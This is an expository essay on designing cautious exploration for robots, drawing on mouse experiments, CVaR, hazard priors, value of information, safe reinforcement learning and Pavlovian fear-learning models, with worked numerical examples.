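Short visits make longer ones seem safer because longer visits begin with the same turns. But short visits provide no evidence about the risk that later turns add, so a mouse that expects the fourth turn to be very dangerous may keep its visits short even after learning that short visits are safe.

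The mouse approaches the object only because of an exploration bonus. It has a pool of curiosity about the object, which drains during visits (faster on confident ones) and refills at a steady rate. When the pool is full, the mouse spends only one turn in the nest between visits. When the pool is low, the mouse has to wait until its curiosity again outweighs the danger.

Finally, the mouse plans with nested CVaR, so a lower α makes it more risk-averse and favours short, cautious visits.

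### What separated brave mice from timid ones

Shen and Dayan sorted the mice into three groups:

| Group | Mice | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Brave | 12 | Switched to confident visits, then spent less time at the object |
| Intermediate | 5 | Switched to confident visits and kept up their time at the object |
| Timid | 9 | Never switched, and eventually spent less time at the object |

The line between brave and intermediate mice is somewhat arbitrary. A few of the brave mice did not show a statistically significant decline, though Shen and Dayan report that moving them would have changed the results little.

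The fitted estimates of θ₂ were similar across groups, at 0.22 for brave mice, 0.26 for intermediate mice and 0.28 for timid mice, which explains why every mouse started cautiously. The groups differed more in their priors about longer visits. Timid mice expected the hazard to rise steeply with time at the object, and their priors were firm, so safe visits changed them little. Brave mice expected a gentler rise and had looser priors. Timid mice also tended to have a lower α.

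In the model, a timid mouse's curiosity runs low before its visits have made the object seem safe. It then visits rarely and briefly, so it gathers little evidence that the object is safe. Shen and Dayan call this self-censoring. Their model predicts that even the most timid mouse would eventually become confident, since every visit is safe, but Akiti and colleagues' experiment was too short to test this, and the simulation covered only 100 minutes.

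A designer should not copy the value 0.28 into a robot, because it is the chance that an imaginary predator detects a mouse, and it depends on the penalties that Shen and Dayan assigned to travel and death. If they had set a larger penalty for death, a lower chance of detection could have produced the same caution.

The model also simplifies what the mice did. It allows only two kinds of approach, although real mice probably adjust their speed, posture and attention continuously. Shen and Dayan averaged each mouse's visits over long phases, which hides changes from minute to minute. Their simulated visits can only get longer, whereas a few real mice later shortened theirs. In the peer review of *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, one referee said the task is so simple that many other models might fit it. Shen and Dayan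 agreed that a mouse could produce the same behaviour by following a ready-made habit, without calculating any probabilities.

### Pessimism and risk aversion look alike

A mouse may avoid the object because it thinks a predator is likely or because it gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Shen and Dayan's model includes both explanations, but the data could not separate them. The model fitted a timid mouse's behaviour about as well with a higher hazard estimate and a higher α as with a lower hazard estimate and a lower α, which gives more weight to bad outcomes.

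They confirmed the problem by simulating mice with known settings and trying to recover those settings from the behaviour. They recovered the size of the curiosity pool, its refill rate and the firmness of the prior for θ₂ well. For α and the estimate of θ₂, the average fitted values were worse than guessing the same number for every mouse. It may therefore be possible to infer from a mouse's behaviour how readily it changes its mind, even when we cannot tell whether it began as a pessimist or as a risk-averse planner.

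Part of the problem is that Shen and Dayan fitted the model's nine parameters for each mouse, six of them for the hazard prior, to only four or five summary measurements.

With α fixed at 1, which removes risk aversion, the model still reproduced the full range of behaviour equally well when the priors varied. It could not do so when every mouse had the same prior and only α varied. Some mice, for example, progressed from cautious visits of two turns to confident visits of three but never stayed for four. A prior can represent this as a sharp rise in danger at the fourth turn. Lowering α makes a mouse more cautious generally, so a mouse that would have progressed to four turns becomes confident later or not at all. This suggests that the model needs differences in priors, but it doesn't show that the mice were risk-neutral. The comparison also favoured the priors, which had six adjustable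 numbers against one for α.

Pessimism and risk aversion do have different effects in the long run, because evidence can correct a prior but leaves α in place. Consider two robots at a room where, as before, entering earns 10 and damage costs 1,000, so a robot enters only if the hazard it acts on is below 0.01. For hazards this small, CVaR multiplies the robot's estimate by 1/α. The first robot uses plain averages (α = 1) and starts with an estimate of 0.02. The second has α = 0.25 and starts with an estimate of 0.005, which it treats as 0.02. Both priors carry the weight of 100 visits. Both robots refuse to enter, so their owner sends them in under supervision:

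| | Hazard that the pessimistic robot acts on | Hazard that the risk-averse robot acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Before any visit | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| After 1,000 safe visits | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| After 1,000 visits with 5 accidents | 0.0064 | 0.020 |

If no accidents happen, the two robots behave identically after any number of visits, so they can differ only in a room that really is dangerous. After five accidents, the pessimistic robot has learned that the hazard is lower than it feared and goes in, while the risk-averse robot still stays out. The mice's object was harmless, so a longer experiment might not have separated the two explanations. Shen and Dayan suggest using a series of environments. In this simplified case, at least one would need a real hazard.

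A designer can use this difference without knowing which explanation is true of mice. Caution that should fade as the robot learns about a room belongs in the prior, while caution about a lasting risk, such as an irreparable fall from a ledge the robot must pass every day, belongs in α or in the size of the loss. Shen and Dayan also suggest that risk aversion may help in places with dangers the agent hasn't anticipated. But a designer who accounts for the same danger in both the prior and α counts it twice. For example, a robot that estimates a hazard at 0.02 and has an α of 0.25 already acts as if the hazard were 0.08.

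### Experience from another setting

Akiti and colleagues gave nine other mice the test object in their home cages for 30 minutes a day over several days before putting it in the box. These mice still kept their tails behind them at first but soon exposed them, and they spent significantly more time near the object than nine mice that had never seen it.

Shen and Dayan classed eight of the nine mice with a familiar object as brave, one as intermediate and none as timid. They compared the fits with those of 11 brave mice that had met a new object. (They count 12 brave mice elsewhere in the paper.) The mice with a familiar object had lower hazard estimates and firmer priors. Three were almost certain from the start that the object was safe. The other six began cautiously, but they became confident sooner than the brave mice with a new object and were less curious about the object.

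Experience in the cage therefore carried over only partly to the box. The new setting may have made the object seem riskier again, or the mice may have forgotten some of what they had learned. The familiar-object mice also had a higher fitted α, which is odd if α is a stable trait. However, the difference may not be real, because the model cannot separate α from the prior.

The two models differ in how certain they take the mice to be. Akiti and colleagues model mice with a familiar object as starting with a low estimate of threat but high uncertainty, whereas in Shen and Dayan's fits these mice are more certain than the others. If a robot has worked around a particular forklift in one warehouse and meets it again in another, a lower starting hazard estimate seems reasonable, but the mouse results don't establish how confident the robot should be in that estimate.

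### A pessimistic estimate or a firm belief

A designer can make a new robot cautious by raising its starting estimate or by making it revise that estimate more slowly. The priors below use the same tally as the model, so a prior "worth 20 visits" has *a* + *b* = 20.

| Starting estimate | Prior worth | After an accident on the first visit | After 100 safe visits | Safe visits needed to reach 0.01 |
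|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20 visits | 0.067 | 0.003 | 20 |
| 0.02 | 500 visits | 0.022 | 0.017 | 500 |
| 0.10 | 20 visits | 0.143 | 0.017 | 180 |
| 0.10 | 500 visits | 0.102 | 0.083 | 4,500 |

The robot with a loose estimate of 0.10 initially rates the danger five times as high as the one with a firm estimate of 0.02. After 100 safe visits they have the same estimate, and the initially warier robot reaches 0.01 much sooner. A firm estimate also changes less after harm. An accident on the first visit barely moves the estimate of 0.02, so a robot that is wrongly confident a dangerous room is safe keeps underestimating the danger.

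A pessimistic but loose prior is therefore a sensible default when the designer knows little about a place. A firm prior as strong as 500 visits should rest on about 500 comparable visits. The safe-visit counts also assume that the robot makes the visits. If its risk estimate is above its threshold, it will avoid the place, so someone has to supervise its visits or provide the evidence in another way.

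The mouse results cannot show that loose priors are better in general, because a mouse that relaxes quickly in a harmless box loses nothing. With a real predator, a few lucky visits could make the same mouse overconfident, and Shen and Dayan note that a clever predator could wait until its prey had relaxed. The robot faces a similar risk even without an adversary, since a stairwell floor that is dry for its first 20 visits may be wet on the next.

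### Where a robot's prior can come from

A robot can have thousands of accidents in a simulator without being damaged. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) describes a method that trains a group of neural networks on simulated runs of a four-legged robot. Each network predicts whether the robot will get through the next short period without a failure that ends the run. The method combines the predictions using CVaR, which gives more weight to the more pessimistic ones. In simulation, the method reduced catastrophic failures when the robot's actions were noisy, something pushed the robot or the terrain changed.

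Such a group of networks can supply both parts of a prior. Their typical prediction gives the estimate, and their disagreement indicates how readily the robot should revise it. Applying CVaR to the disagreement makes the robot cautious where the networks differ. This caution would fade if more data brought the networks into agreement, as a pessimistic prior would, even though the designer had set it with an α. The networks can also agree and still be wrong, because they all learn from the same simulator. If it models wet floors badly, a million simulated crossings repeat the same mistake and should not count as a million real ones.

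Simulation can also teach a robot safe habits. *SLAC* (2025) describes a robot that learns a set of basic movements in simulation before it practises tasks in the real world. The training penalises large or abrupt actions, collisions and excessive force, and the same penalties worked for all the real-robot tasks. The robot starts out gentler, but it has no hazard probability to revise after a safe visit or an accident.

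A company with many robots can use their combined records to set a new robot's starting estimate of risk. If robots of the same model have entered 1,000 similar rooms and had five accidents, the estimate is 0.005 accidents per visit. If the designer gives each recorded visit full weight, an accident on the new robot's first visit raises the estimate only to 0.006. If the designer suspects that the new building is different and counts each recorded visit as a tenth of one, the starting estimate stays at 0.005, but an accident on the first visit raises it to 0.015. With a threshold of 0.01, the robot would then stop entering.

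Shen and Dayan suggest that cautious animals could similarly learn by watching bolder ones, though their mice explored alone. They also cite evidence that caution varies with local danger. Fish from waters with many predators inspect a predator more often but stay farther away, and ground squirrels that live alongside a particular predator stay farther from it than squirrels that don't. These comparisons don't show whether the caution is inherited or learned, but they give a designer a reason to set a different prior for each type of building instead of giving every robot the same one.

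Demonstrations are a third source, since a robot can learn to copy an expert's actions before it starts learning by trial and error. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) observes that most such work uses the expert's data to initialise the part of the system that chooses actions, and pays much less attention to the part that estimates how well things will turn out. A hazard prior belongs in the second part. If an expert enters a room 200 times without an accident, those entries can count as 200 safe visits for a robot that is as capable as the expert. The demonstrations provide no such evidence about rooms the expert never entered, which may have been dangerous or may just have contained nothing the expert needed.

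## Looking before committing

A robot that avoids a room because of its prior cannot correct that prior by visiting, so it needs another source of evidence. Animals often get such evidence through risk assessment, a third option besides approach and retreat. Rats did this at the edge of a shock grid, and the mice that Shen and Dayan modelled did it around a new object.

*Before Agents Decide* (2026) draws on an older distinction between pragmatic actions, which directly advance a task, and epistemic actions, which uncover information or make it easier to use. For a robot sent to fetch something, peering round a door is an epistemic action because it can help the robot decide whether to go in.

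### When a look is worth its cost

Take the room from earlier, where entering earns 10 and damage costs 1,000. Suppose the only possible danger is an open stairwell, which would make the hazard 0.05 per entry. Entering is then worth 10 − 50 = −40 on average if there is a stairwell and 10 if there isn't. A camera that always detects a stairwell lets the robot enter only the safe rooms:

| Chance of a stairwell | Best choice without looking | Value without looking | Value with a free look | Most the robot should pay to look |
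|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Enter | 9.5 | 9.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | Enter | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.2 | Either | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.4 | Stay out | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | Stay out | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Looking first helps a robot most when it is undecided, and helps little when the robot would almost certainly do the same thing anyway. Indecision is also when Gray and McNaughton's behavioural inhibition system would halt an animal. *Value of Information* (2026) applies this principle to software assistants that can ask their users questions, valuing an answer by how much it is expected to improve the final action rather than by information gain alone.

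Looking carries its own risk. If leaning through the doorway has a 1-in-200 chance of damaging the robot, the expected loss from looking is 5, which is too much when the chance of a stairwell is 0.1. Looking must also provide information about the hazard in question. If the only danger is random slips with a known hazard of 0.005, looking into the room has no value.

Sensors also make mistakes. *Risk-Aware Decision Policies for Agents Under Noisy Perception* (2026) points out that many simulations of predators and prey let agents identify threats reliably, although real animals act on beliefs that may be wrong. If the robot's camera misses one stairwell in five and never raises a false alarm, a look in the undecided case is worth 6.4 instead of 8. A second look from the same spot may add little, because glare that hid the stairwell the first time will probably hide it again.

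The robot can still learn far more from one look than from one entry. If it learned only from whether it got damaged, one safe entry would lower its estimated chance of a stairwell from 0.2 to just 0.192.

An agent can also spend too much on looking before it commits. In an example from *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), two language-model agents could pay to inspect 14 options before choosing one. Both found the best option, worth 93.29, within the first few inspections. One stopped after eight, having paid 27, and finished with 66.29. The other inspected all 14, paid 134 and finished with −40.71.

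### Eight mice and a learning agent

*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a reinforcement-learning agent would learn to look before committing. Eight thirsty mice crossed a hexagonal arena with obstacles to reach water while a robot hunted them. The robot chased any mouse it could see and otherwise drove to a random place it couldn't see. A mouse that came within 27.5 centimetres of the robot counted as caught and got a blast of air.

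The agent controlled a simulated mouse in a copy of the arena. It could see the predator only when nothing blocked the view, and it could choose to stay still. It learned with TD-MPC2, an algorithm that builds a model of its surroundings and plans a few steps ahead. Han and colleagues later modified this agent to make it more cautious:

| | Mice | Standard agent | Modified agent |
|---|---|---|---|
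| Reached the goal without being caught | 86% | About 80% | Not reported |
| Share of the arena visited | 77% | 21.3% | Not reported |
| Overlap with the places mice visited | – | 20.9% | 86.1% |
| Runs that began with waiting | 27.7% | 0% | 32.4% |
| Average length of a run, in quarter-second steps | 14.0 | 7.1 | About 14 |

A run counted as starting with a wait if the animal or agent moved less than a tenth of the arena's width in its first six steps. Mice often paused at the entrance or behind obstacles when they could not see the robot, and they kept close to the walls in about 70% of their runs. The standard agent went straight for the goal and never followed a wall. Two other learning algorithms, DQN and SAC, also ended up never waiting.

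### Making the agent more like a mouse

Han and colleagues first changed how the agent learned from bad experiences. Many learning agents store past experiences in a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it. In short tests, the agent learned best when half of the experiences in each sample were negative. In the longer experiments, the main change was to multiply the penalty in negative experiences by 200. The agent then took more varied routes and kept closer to the walls, but unlike mice, it still did not wait at the entrance.

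The researchers next tried surprise minimisation, which penalises an agent for reaching states that its past experience makes unlikely. They measured surprise by the agent's prediction error. They hoped the agent would wait until it could see what was coming, but it did not wait, and its routes barely changed. Surprise minimisation also seemed to cancel much of the benefit of the amplified penalties.

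Han and colleagues' explanation is that the method penalises every surprising change, including an escape from danger to safety. It can also discourage an agent from looking where a predator might be, because seeing one is surprising. A simpler problem may be the sign of the added reward. The paper gives this reward as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the state. This is larger for unlikely states, so the formula, taken literally, rewards surprise. It may be only a slip in the notation, but if the program used the same sign, the experiment did not test surprise minimisation.

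The change that did produce waiting was a penalty on variance. When the agent updates its estimate of an action's value, it aims for a target made up of the immediate reward and the value of the state that follows. Han and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the second part:

target = *r* + γ[*Q*(*s*′, π(*s*′)) − κ Var_*a* *Q*(*s*′, *a*)]

Here *s*′ is the next state, π(*s*′) is the action the agent would choose there, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The variance measures how much the estimated values of the possible actions differ. Suppose the agent is in the open near the predator, where half the actions are worth 4 and half are worth −4. The variance is 16, so with κ = 0.1 the state loses 1.6 in value. A state behind a wall, where every action is worth about 1, loses almost nothing. The agent therefore learns to avoid places where a wrong move would be harmful.

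Penalizing variance across actions is different from avoiding places the robot knows too little about. At a ledge the robot has mapped perfectly, stepping off is disastrous and turning back is harmless, so the variance is large even though there is nothing left to learn. In an unfamiliar room where every action seems equally good, the variance is zero, though looking around might be valuable. Han and colleagues calculated the variance over 400 actions and five separate networks, so disagreement between the networks also adds to the penalty. But the agent can't tell from a high penalty whether the choice matters or it needs more information.

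### Does the agent lack self-preservation?

The reward settings in Han and colleagues' study suggest that their reinforcement-learning agent took risks because doing so earned more reward on average. Han and colleagues instead conclude that such agents lack a self-preservation instinct and will risk "death" to save a little time. The agent received +1 for reaching the goal uncaught and −1 for an air blast, because the researchers considered both the water and the blast mild. If every run ends in one or the other, running is better than staying put whenever the chance of capture is below 50%. At 20%, the expected reward for a run is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

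The agent might still have done better by waiting. The discount factor was 0.995 per step, so seven extra steps reduce the value of a run by only about 3.4%. Waiting would be worthwhile if it raised the success rate from 80% to just over 81%. If waiting explains why the mice succeeded 86% of the time, the agent missed a better strategy, but if the mice did better for some other reason, the direct route may have been right. The modified agent's success rate would help settle this, but Han and colleagues do not report it.

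Multiplying the penalty by 200 also changes the problem. With capture at −200, running beats staying put only if the chance of capture is below about 0.5%. A designer who wants that much caution can set the penalty to −200. The mice may have effectively faced a similar penalty, since to a mouse a large object chasing it could be lethal, even if the air blast was mild.

The rise in overlap from 20.9% to 86.1% is weak evidence of safety, because overlap measures only whether the agent and the mice went to the same places, not how often or how they did so. An agent that wandered through every cell would share 77% of the arena with the mice. Han and colleagues also collected data from two modified agents, with κ at 0.1 and 0.2, which could have widened the coverage. They describe the method as a proof of concept because training was unstable and caution appeared only under particular settings.

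The similar rates of waiting are better evidence that the modified agent behaves like a mouse, but they don't show that it waits in order to look. Bach's players also waited when there was nothing to learn. A stronger test would check whether the agent's route depends on what it sees while waiting.

### Language models near a predator

Han and colleagues also let GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, control the simulated mouse. It wrote that it was moving cautiously, but it entered the arena without waiting. They ran only a few trials because of the cost. They describe the prompt as neutral, but in it they asked for a "small step" each time, never mentioned waiting and included a sample answer that moved toward the goal.

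The same model, GPT-4o, was much more hesitant in another experiment. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested eight language models by telling them to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone and warning them that stepping on the poison would kill them. GPT-4o went for the treasure in only 33% of runs, compared with 100% when the path was safe, and spent an average of 11 steps hesitating near the edge. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, so there were probably only about six runs per condition. The models that went in were also following an instruction, so it is hard to call them reckless.

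*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more recent experiment, which put Llama-3.3-70B through a foraging game that 764 people had also played. Players chose among nine locations, where better rewards came with a higher chance of attack, and had to learn the danger from experience. Without a persona in its prompt, the model was more cautious than people. Predators caught it on 23.8% of trials, compared with 32.7% for people, and it earned about the same (11.6 points per trial against 11.4). A risk-averse persona lowered its capture rate to 14.5%, and a risk-seeking persona raised it to 58.1%. The risk-seeking version also earned the most, so boldness was rewarded in this game too. A designer can't assume that a language model will give a robot a fixed level of caution when a few sentences can change it this much.

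The foraging game had no option to look first. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether language models know when to look, though without a predator. In its simplest case, a prize worth 1 is in one of two boxes, and checking a box first reduces the prize to γ. If the likelier box has probability *p*, guessing is worth *p* and checking is worth γ, so the agent should guess only if *p* is greater than γ. Even a small model could follow the best policy when it was given the probabilities. In more realistic tasks, models did not judge well by themselves when to check, and they improved when they received explicit estimates. A language model that controls a robot may therefore need its hazard prior stated in numbers.

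Looking can also do harm. A look that uses no resources can't hurt a lone decision-maker who can ignore the result, unless it removes an option. A robot that nudges a box to see behind it may knock the box down the stairs. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether models notice such effects, using stories in which an agent can read records and then travel back in time to change something, but can't change anything it has read about. In stories where one record was better left unread, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read it in 56% of runs, GPT-6 Luna in 39% and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28%. A note on every record, warning that reading it could make some changes impossible, reduced these figures to 1%, 6% and 3%. For a robot, this suggests attaching a warning about possible side effects to each inspection action instead of stating a general rule once.

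### Putting a value on information

A designer can reward looking directly instead of hoping that a penalty will produce it. Zaghw, Dayan and Antonov (2026), in *Weight a moment*, calculate how much an agent could gain by learning an action's true worth, allowing for its aversion to risk. They score each action as

Ψ = average return − λ × standard deviation of the return

where a larger λ means more risk aversion. The agent doesn't know the true scores, so it keeps a range of plausible ones for each action. For an action *a* that doesn't currently look best, the value of information is

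E[max(0, Ψ(*a*) − average Ψ of the best action)]

For the action that looks best, this value is what the agent could gain by discovering that the runner-up is better. The agent adds each action's value to its average score and picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose staying out of a room has a score of 0, and entering has a score of either 8 or −10 with equal probability. Entering averages −1, so a robot that ignored the value of information would stay out. Learning that the score is 8 would gain the robot 8, and learning that it is −10 would gain it nothing, because it would stay out anyway. The information is worth 4 on average. Adding this to −1 gives entering a total of 3, so a robot that counted the value of information would enter.

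Zaghw and colleagues tested the method on a version of the balloon task in which the balloon becomes more likely to burst with each pump and always bursts by the tenth. The best plan is to stop after five pumps with λ = 0, after two with λ = 1 and after one with λ = 2. With the two risk-averse settings, their agent came close to the best plan sooner than a comparison agent that did not track its uncertainty, and burst far fewer balloons. The comparison agent took too many risks early and became too cautious later. But it also explored by sometimes choosing actions at random, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of valuing information under risk.

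In this task, the only way to learn about pumping is to pump. The formula also assumes that an attempt reveals the action's true score, although one safe entry may reveal very little about a room. A burst balloon costs one round's earnings, but a robot that enters a room to find out whether it is dangerous may not get another try. If the robot can look from the doorway, the designer should assign the information value of 4 to looking, and let the robot enter only if it sees that the score is 8.

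*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) restricts where an agent may gather information. Its agent, like SBSRL's, considers only policies that stay within the cost limit under every plausible model. Among those policies, it first chooses the ones that take it where its models are most uncertain. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to pursuing reward. The theoretical safety guarantee is like SOOPER's and also requires a safe starting policy.

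In two simulated balancing tasks, the agent incurred no safety costs during ten episodes of exploration, while a version that relied on its average model did. However, the cautious version ended with a lower reward. For tasks in which the agent learned from camera images, As and colleagues first let it collect 200,000 steps of data without enforcing the safety limit. It then broke the limit much less than other methods did, but still broke it sometimes. A physical robot would need a simulator or close supervision for that initial period.

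Like CoLSafe-MDP, ActSafe explores even when what it learns would not affect a decision. A designer could use ActSafe's pessimistic test to decide where the robot may stand while it looks, and the value of information to decide what it should look at.

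## Keeping threat separate from reward and relaxing it as uncertainty falls

A robot that has looked into a room, or been damaged in one, has to store what it learned about the danger. The designer can count harm as negative reward, so that the robot keeps a single estimate of how good each action is, or have the robot keep a separate record of harm that rewards do not change. A separate record also lets the designer adjust the weight given to harm, for example by lowering it as the robot gets to know a place.

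### One signal or two

When threat and reward share a single signal, gains can offset harm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that if a collision carries a penalty of 100, an agent may still choose to collide when it expects enough reward elsewhere.

A large enough penalty can prevent this. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calculates how large it must be when each action has only one possible result and an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there forever, receiving a penalty of *C* at every step. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and a mistake leads to the unsafe state *H* steps later. The agent can collect at most 1 per step before the penalties begin, so the mistake is worse than staying safe and earning nothing if *C* is greater than γ^(−*H*) − 1. This threshold is 0.11 for a delay of 10 steps and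 1.7 for a delay of 100. The penalty must be larger when harm comes later because discounting reduces the weight of later penalties.

*ROSARL* (2023) argues that designers should improve the reward function instead of adding a second signal. It derives a penalty and proves that an agent trained with it minimises the probability of reaching unsafe states. But according to *CSPO* (2026), penalties often have to be large and specific to the problem, which can make learning noisier and the agent too cautious.

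*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the usual Lagrangian method of solving a CMDP. The CMDP keeps cost separate from reward, but for any given λ the method merges them into a single signal. The separate record of cost is still useful because it shows when λ has to rise.

### Learning what not to do

Robotics researchers had tried a stronger separation in 2017. MaxPain, an algorithm from Elfwing and Seymour (2017), in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, learns "what to do" from rewards and "what not to do" from punishments, and combines the two when it chooses an action. It splits each outcome into a positive part *r*⁺ and a negative part *r*⁻ and moves two estimates towards different targets:

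reward target = *r*⁺ + γ max *Q*⁺(*s*′, *a*′)

pain target = *r*⁻ + γ min *Q*⁻(*s*′, *a*′)

The "min" makes the pain estimate pessimistic because it is calculated as if the agent will always take the most painful action available next. Suppose a fall has a pain value of −10 and γ is 0.9. A learner that used the best next action instead would predict no pain from walking up to a ledge, since the robot could still turn back. MaxPain predicts −9 for the step that brings the robot to the ledge and −8.1 for the step before, so its estimate turns negative before the robot reaches the ledge.

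Elfwing and Seymour reported much safer early exploration in a grid world and in a version of mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill. In *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, Wang and Uchibe (2024) later confirmed in two small simulations that warnings spread well under a "min" rule and poorly under a "max" rule. They also gave the pain learner its own store of experiences, because an agent that avoids pain collects little data about it.

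In the newest version, each learner's policy influences what the other learns. Wang and Uchibe (2026) tested it in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, in three mazes with a reward of 5 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.5 for a collision. It had a steadier collision rate than the 2024 version and took about equally efficient paths, but learned slightly more slowly at first. The comparison may favour the new method because Wang and Uchibe tuned it for these mazes but took the other methods' settings from earlier work.

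Wang and Uchibe contrast their approach, which learns from failures, with safe reinforcement learning, which tries to prevent them. Learning from failures is acceptable when failure means bumping into a simulated wall, but a robot at the top of a staircase would need to have already learned its pain estimates elsewhere.

### A fear learner with an adjustable weight

MaxPain learns how painful each action is. Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, used a cruder fear learner, closer to the Pavlovian system in animals. It learns only how much pain a place predicts, and it always pushes the agent to withdraw. An *instrumental* learner, which learns what each action earns, works beside it. At every step, the agent does five things:

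1. It extracts the pain from the total feedback *R*:
   *p* = −min(*R*, 0)
2. It updates the instrumental estimate, which includes pain as well as reward:
   δ = *R* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)
   new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + αδ
3. It updates the pain that the place predicts:
   new *V*_*p*(*s*) = old *V*_*p*(*s*) + α[*p* + γ*V*_*p*(*s*′) − old *V*_*p*(*s*)]
4. It updates a running average Ω of surprise, the size of δ regardless of its sign, and converts this into a weight ω between 0 and 1:
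   new Ω = (1 − η) × old Ω + η|δ|
   ω = min(κΩ, 1)
5. It scores each action and usually picks one with a high score:
   score = (1 − ω)*Q*(*s*, *a*) + ω*V*_*p*(*s*) for withdrawal
   score = (1 − ω)*Q*(*s*, *a*) for anything else

Here η sets how fast the average moves and κ scales surprise to a weight.

Suppose a robot at a door has *Q* = 0.6 for entering, *Q* = 0.2 for backing away and *V*_*p* = 0.5. With ω = 0, it prefers to enter. With ω = 0.5, entering scores 0.3 and backing away scores 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35, so it prefers to back away. The preference changes at ω ≈ 0.44.

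With η = 0.1, κ = 2 and Ω starting at zero, two consecutive surprises of size 1 raise ω to 0.2 and then to 0.38. After ten steps without surprise, ω falls to 0.13.

In their simulations, Mahajan and colleagues started Ω at zero because they saw no principled way to choose another value. The agent therefore had no fear on its first step, when it knew least. Pleasant surprises also raise ω. With their settings, the first arrival at the goal produces a surprise of 1, while the first step onto a painful square normally produces a surprise of 0.1. A robot that must be careful before its first accident also needs a hazard prior or a starting Ω well above zero.

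The agent also has to know which actions count as withdrawal. Mahajan and colleagues pre-trained the withdrawal responses in the same grid, using only punishments and random starting points, and regard this as a stand-in for evolution. A robot's designer could do the same in a simulator or write the responses by hand. But withdrawal is sometimes dangerous, for example when a robot has a staircase behind it. The fear learner, unlike MaxPain, cannot learn that backing away hurts, so the correction has to come from *Q*.

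### Safety and efficiency in simulation

The main test was a grid with a goal worth 1 and painful squares that each carried a penalty of 0.1. One move in ten took the agent sideways instead of in its chosen direction. Mahajan and colleagues ran each agent for 1,000 episodes, measuring safety by total pain and efficiency by total steps, and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Weight on fear | Pain | Steps |
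|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 or 0.5 | Less than without fear | More as the weight rises |
| Fixed at 0.9 | High, because the agent loses track of the goal | High |
| Flexible | Almost as little as at 0.5 | Far fewer than at 0.5 |

The flexible weight started high and settled at 0.42. It did not fall to zero because the sideways moves kept producing surprises.

It is hard to say how much of the benefit came from flexibility. Mahajan and colleagues tuned η and κ for each grid but compared the result with only three fixed weights, none near 0.42. A fixed weight of 0.4 might have done nearly as well. They claim only that some settings of the flexible rule ease the trade-off. Pre-training also gave the fearful agents information about the grid that the purely instrumental agent did not use, and the pain totals cover only the 1,000 episodes after pre-training.

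Changing the task gives better evidence for flexibility. When Mahajan and colleagues moved the goal halfway through, the flexible agent found the new location efficiently, while an agent with ω fixed at 0.5 remained rigid. In another grid, where staying still was painful, constant fear often kept the agent from reaching the goal, but the flexible agent overcame its fear and reached it. The best fixed weight also differed from grid to grid, so a designer could not reuse one weight for all of them.

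### Would a larger penalty do as well?

In a T-shaped maze, a larger reward lay beyond a painful patch on one side, and a smaller reward lay on the other, painless side. The purely instrumental agent chose each about equally often. Agents with a higher fixed ω chose the smaller reward more often. Mahajan and colleagues see this as an advantage of a separate fear memory, which later rewards cannot erase.

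For any ω below 1, a large enough reward can still outweigh that memory of pain, even though the memory has not changed. If the value of entering the room in the earlier example rises from 0.6 to 1.0, entering scores 0.5 at ω = 0.5 and beats the 0.35 for backing away. Mahajan and colleagues accordingly describe the limit on losses as soft. A designer who wants a firm limit needs to add a constraint.

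They also concede that an instrumental learner with greater sensitivity to punishment might behave similarly, and they do not argue that a separate fear system is necessary. For example, suppose the near reward is worth 0.5 and the far one is worth 1 but brings 0.4 in pain. An agent that weights reward and pain equally values the far option at 0.6 and takes it, while an agent that gives pain double weight values it at 0.2 and takes the near reward.

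Keeping threat separate from reward lets a robot's designer change the weight on harm at once, whereas an agent that has merged pain into *Q* has to relearn its estimates when the penalty changes. The designer can also inspect *V*_*p* to see where the robot expects harm, while a low *Q* may just mean that there is nothing to gain. Mahajan and colleagues prefer the fear system partly because its brain structures, such as the amygdala, are well known and brain imaging has not reliably located punishment sensitivity, but this matters little for a robot.

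CVaR could also produce cautious choices without a second learner. Mahajan and colleagues argue that CVaR correctly solves the wrong problem, because it optimises only the worst outcomes, whereas Pavlovian fear keeps the ordinary goal, which they consider the right one, but makes errors by biasing the choice of action. CVaR's setting is easier for a designer to interpret, because α = 0.1 means the worst tenth of outcomes. An ω of 0.42 is neither a probability of harm nor a budget, and it depends on the rewards and tuning of one grid.

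### Testing the flexible weight on people

To test whether people adjust fear in this way, Mahajan and colleagues gave 28 volunteers 240 trials each, in which they reached out to a virtual jellyfish or pulled their hand back. For two of the four colours of jellyfish, the right response (touching one, withdrawing from the other) avoided a painful electric shock 80% of the time throughout, and the wrong response usually brought one. For the first 120 trials, the other two colours gave shocks half the time whatever the person did. After that, they became controllable too.

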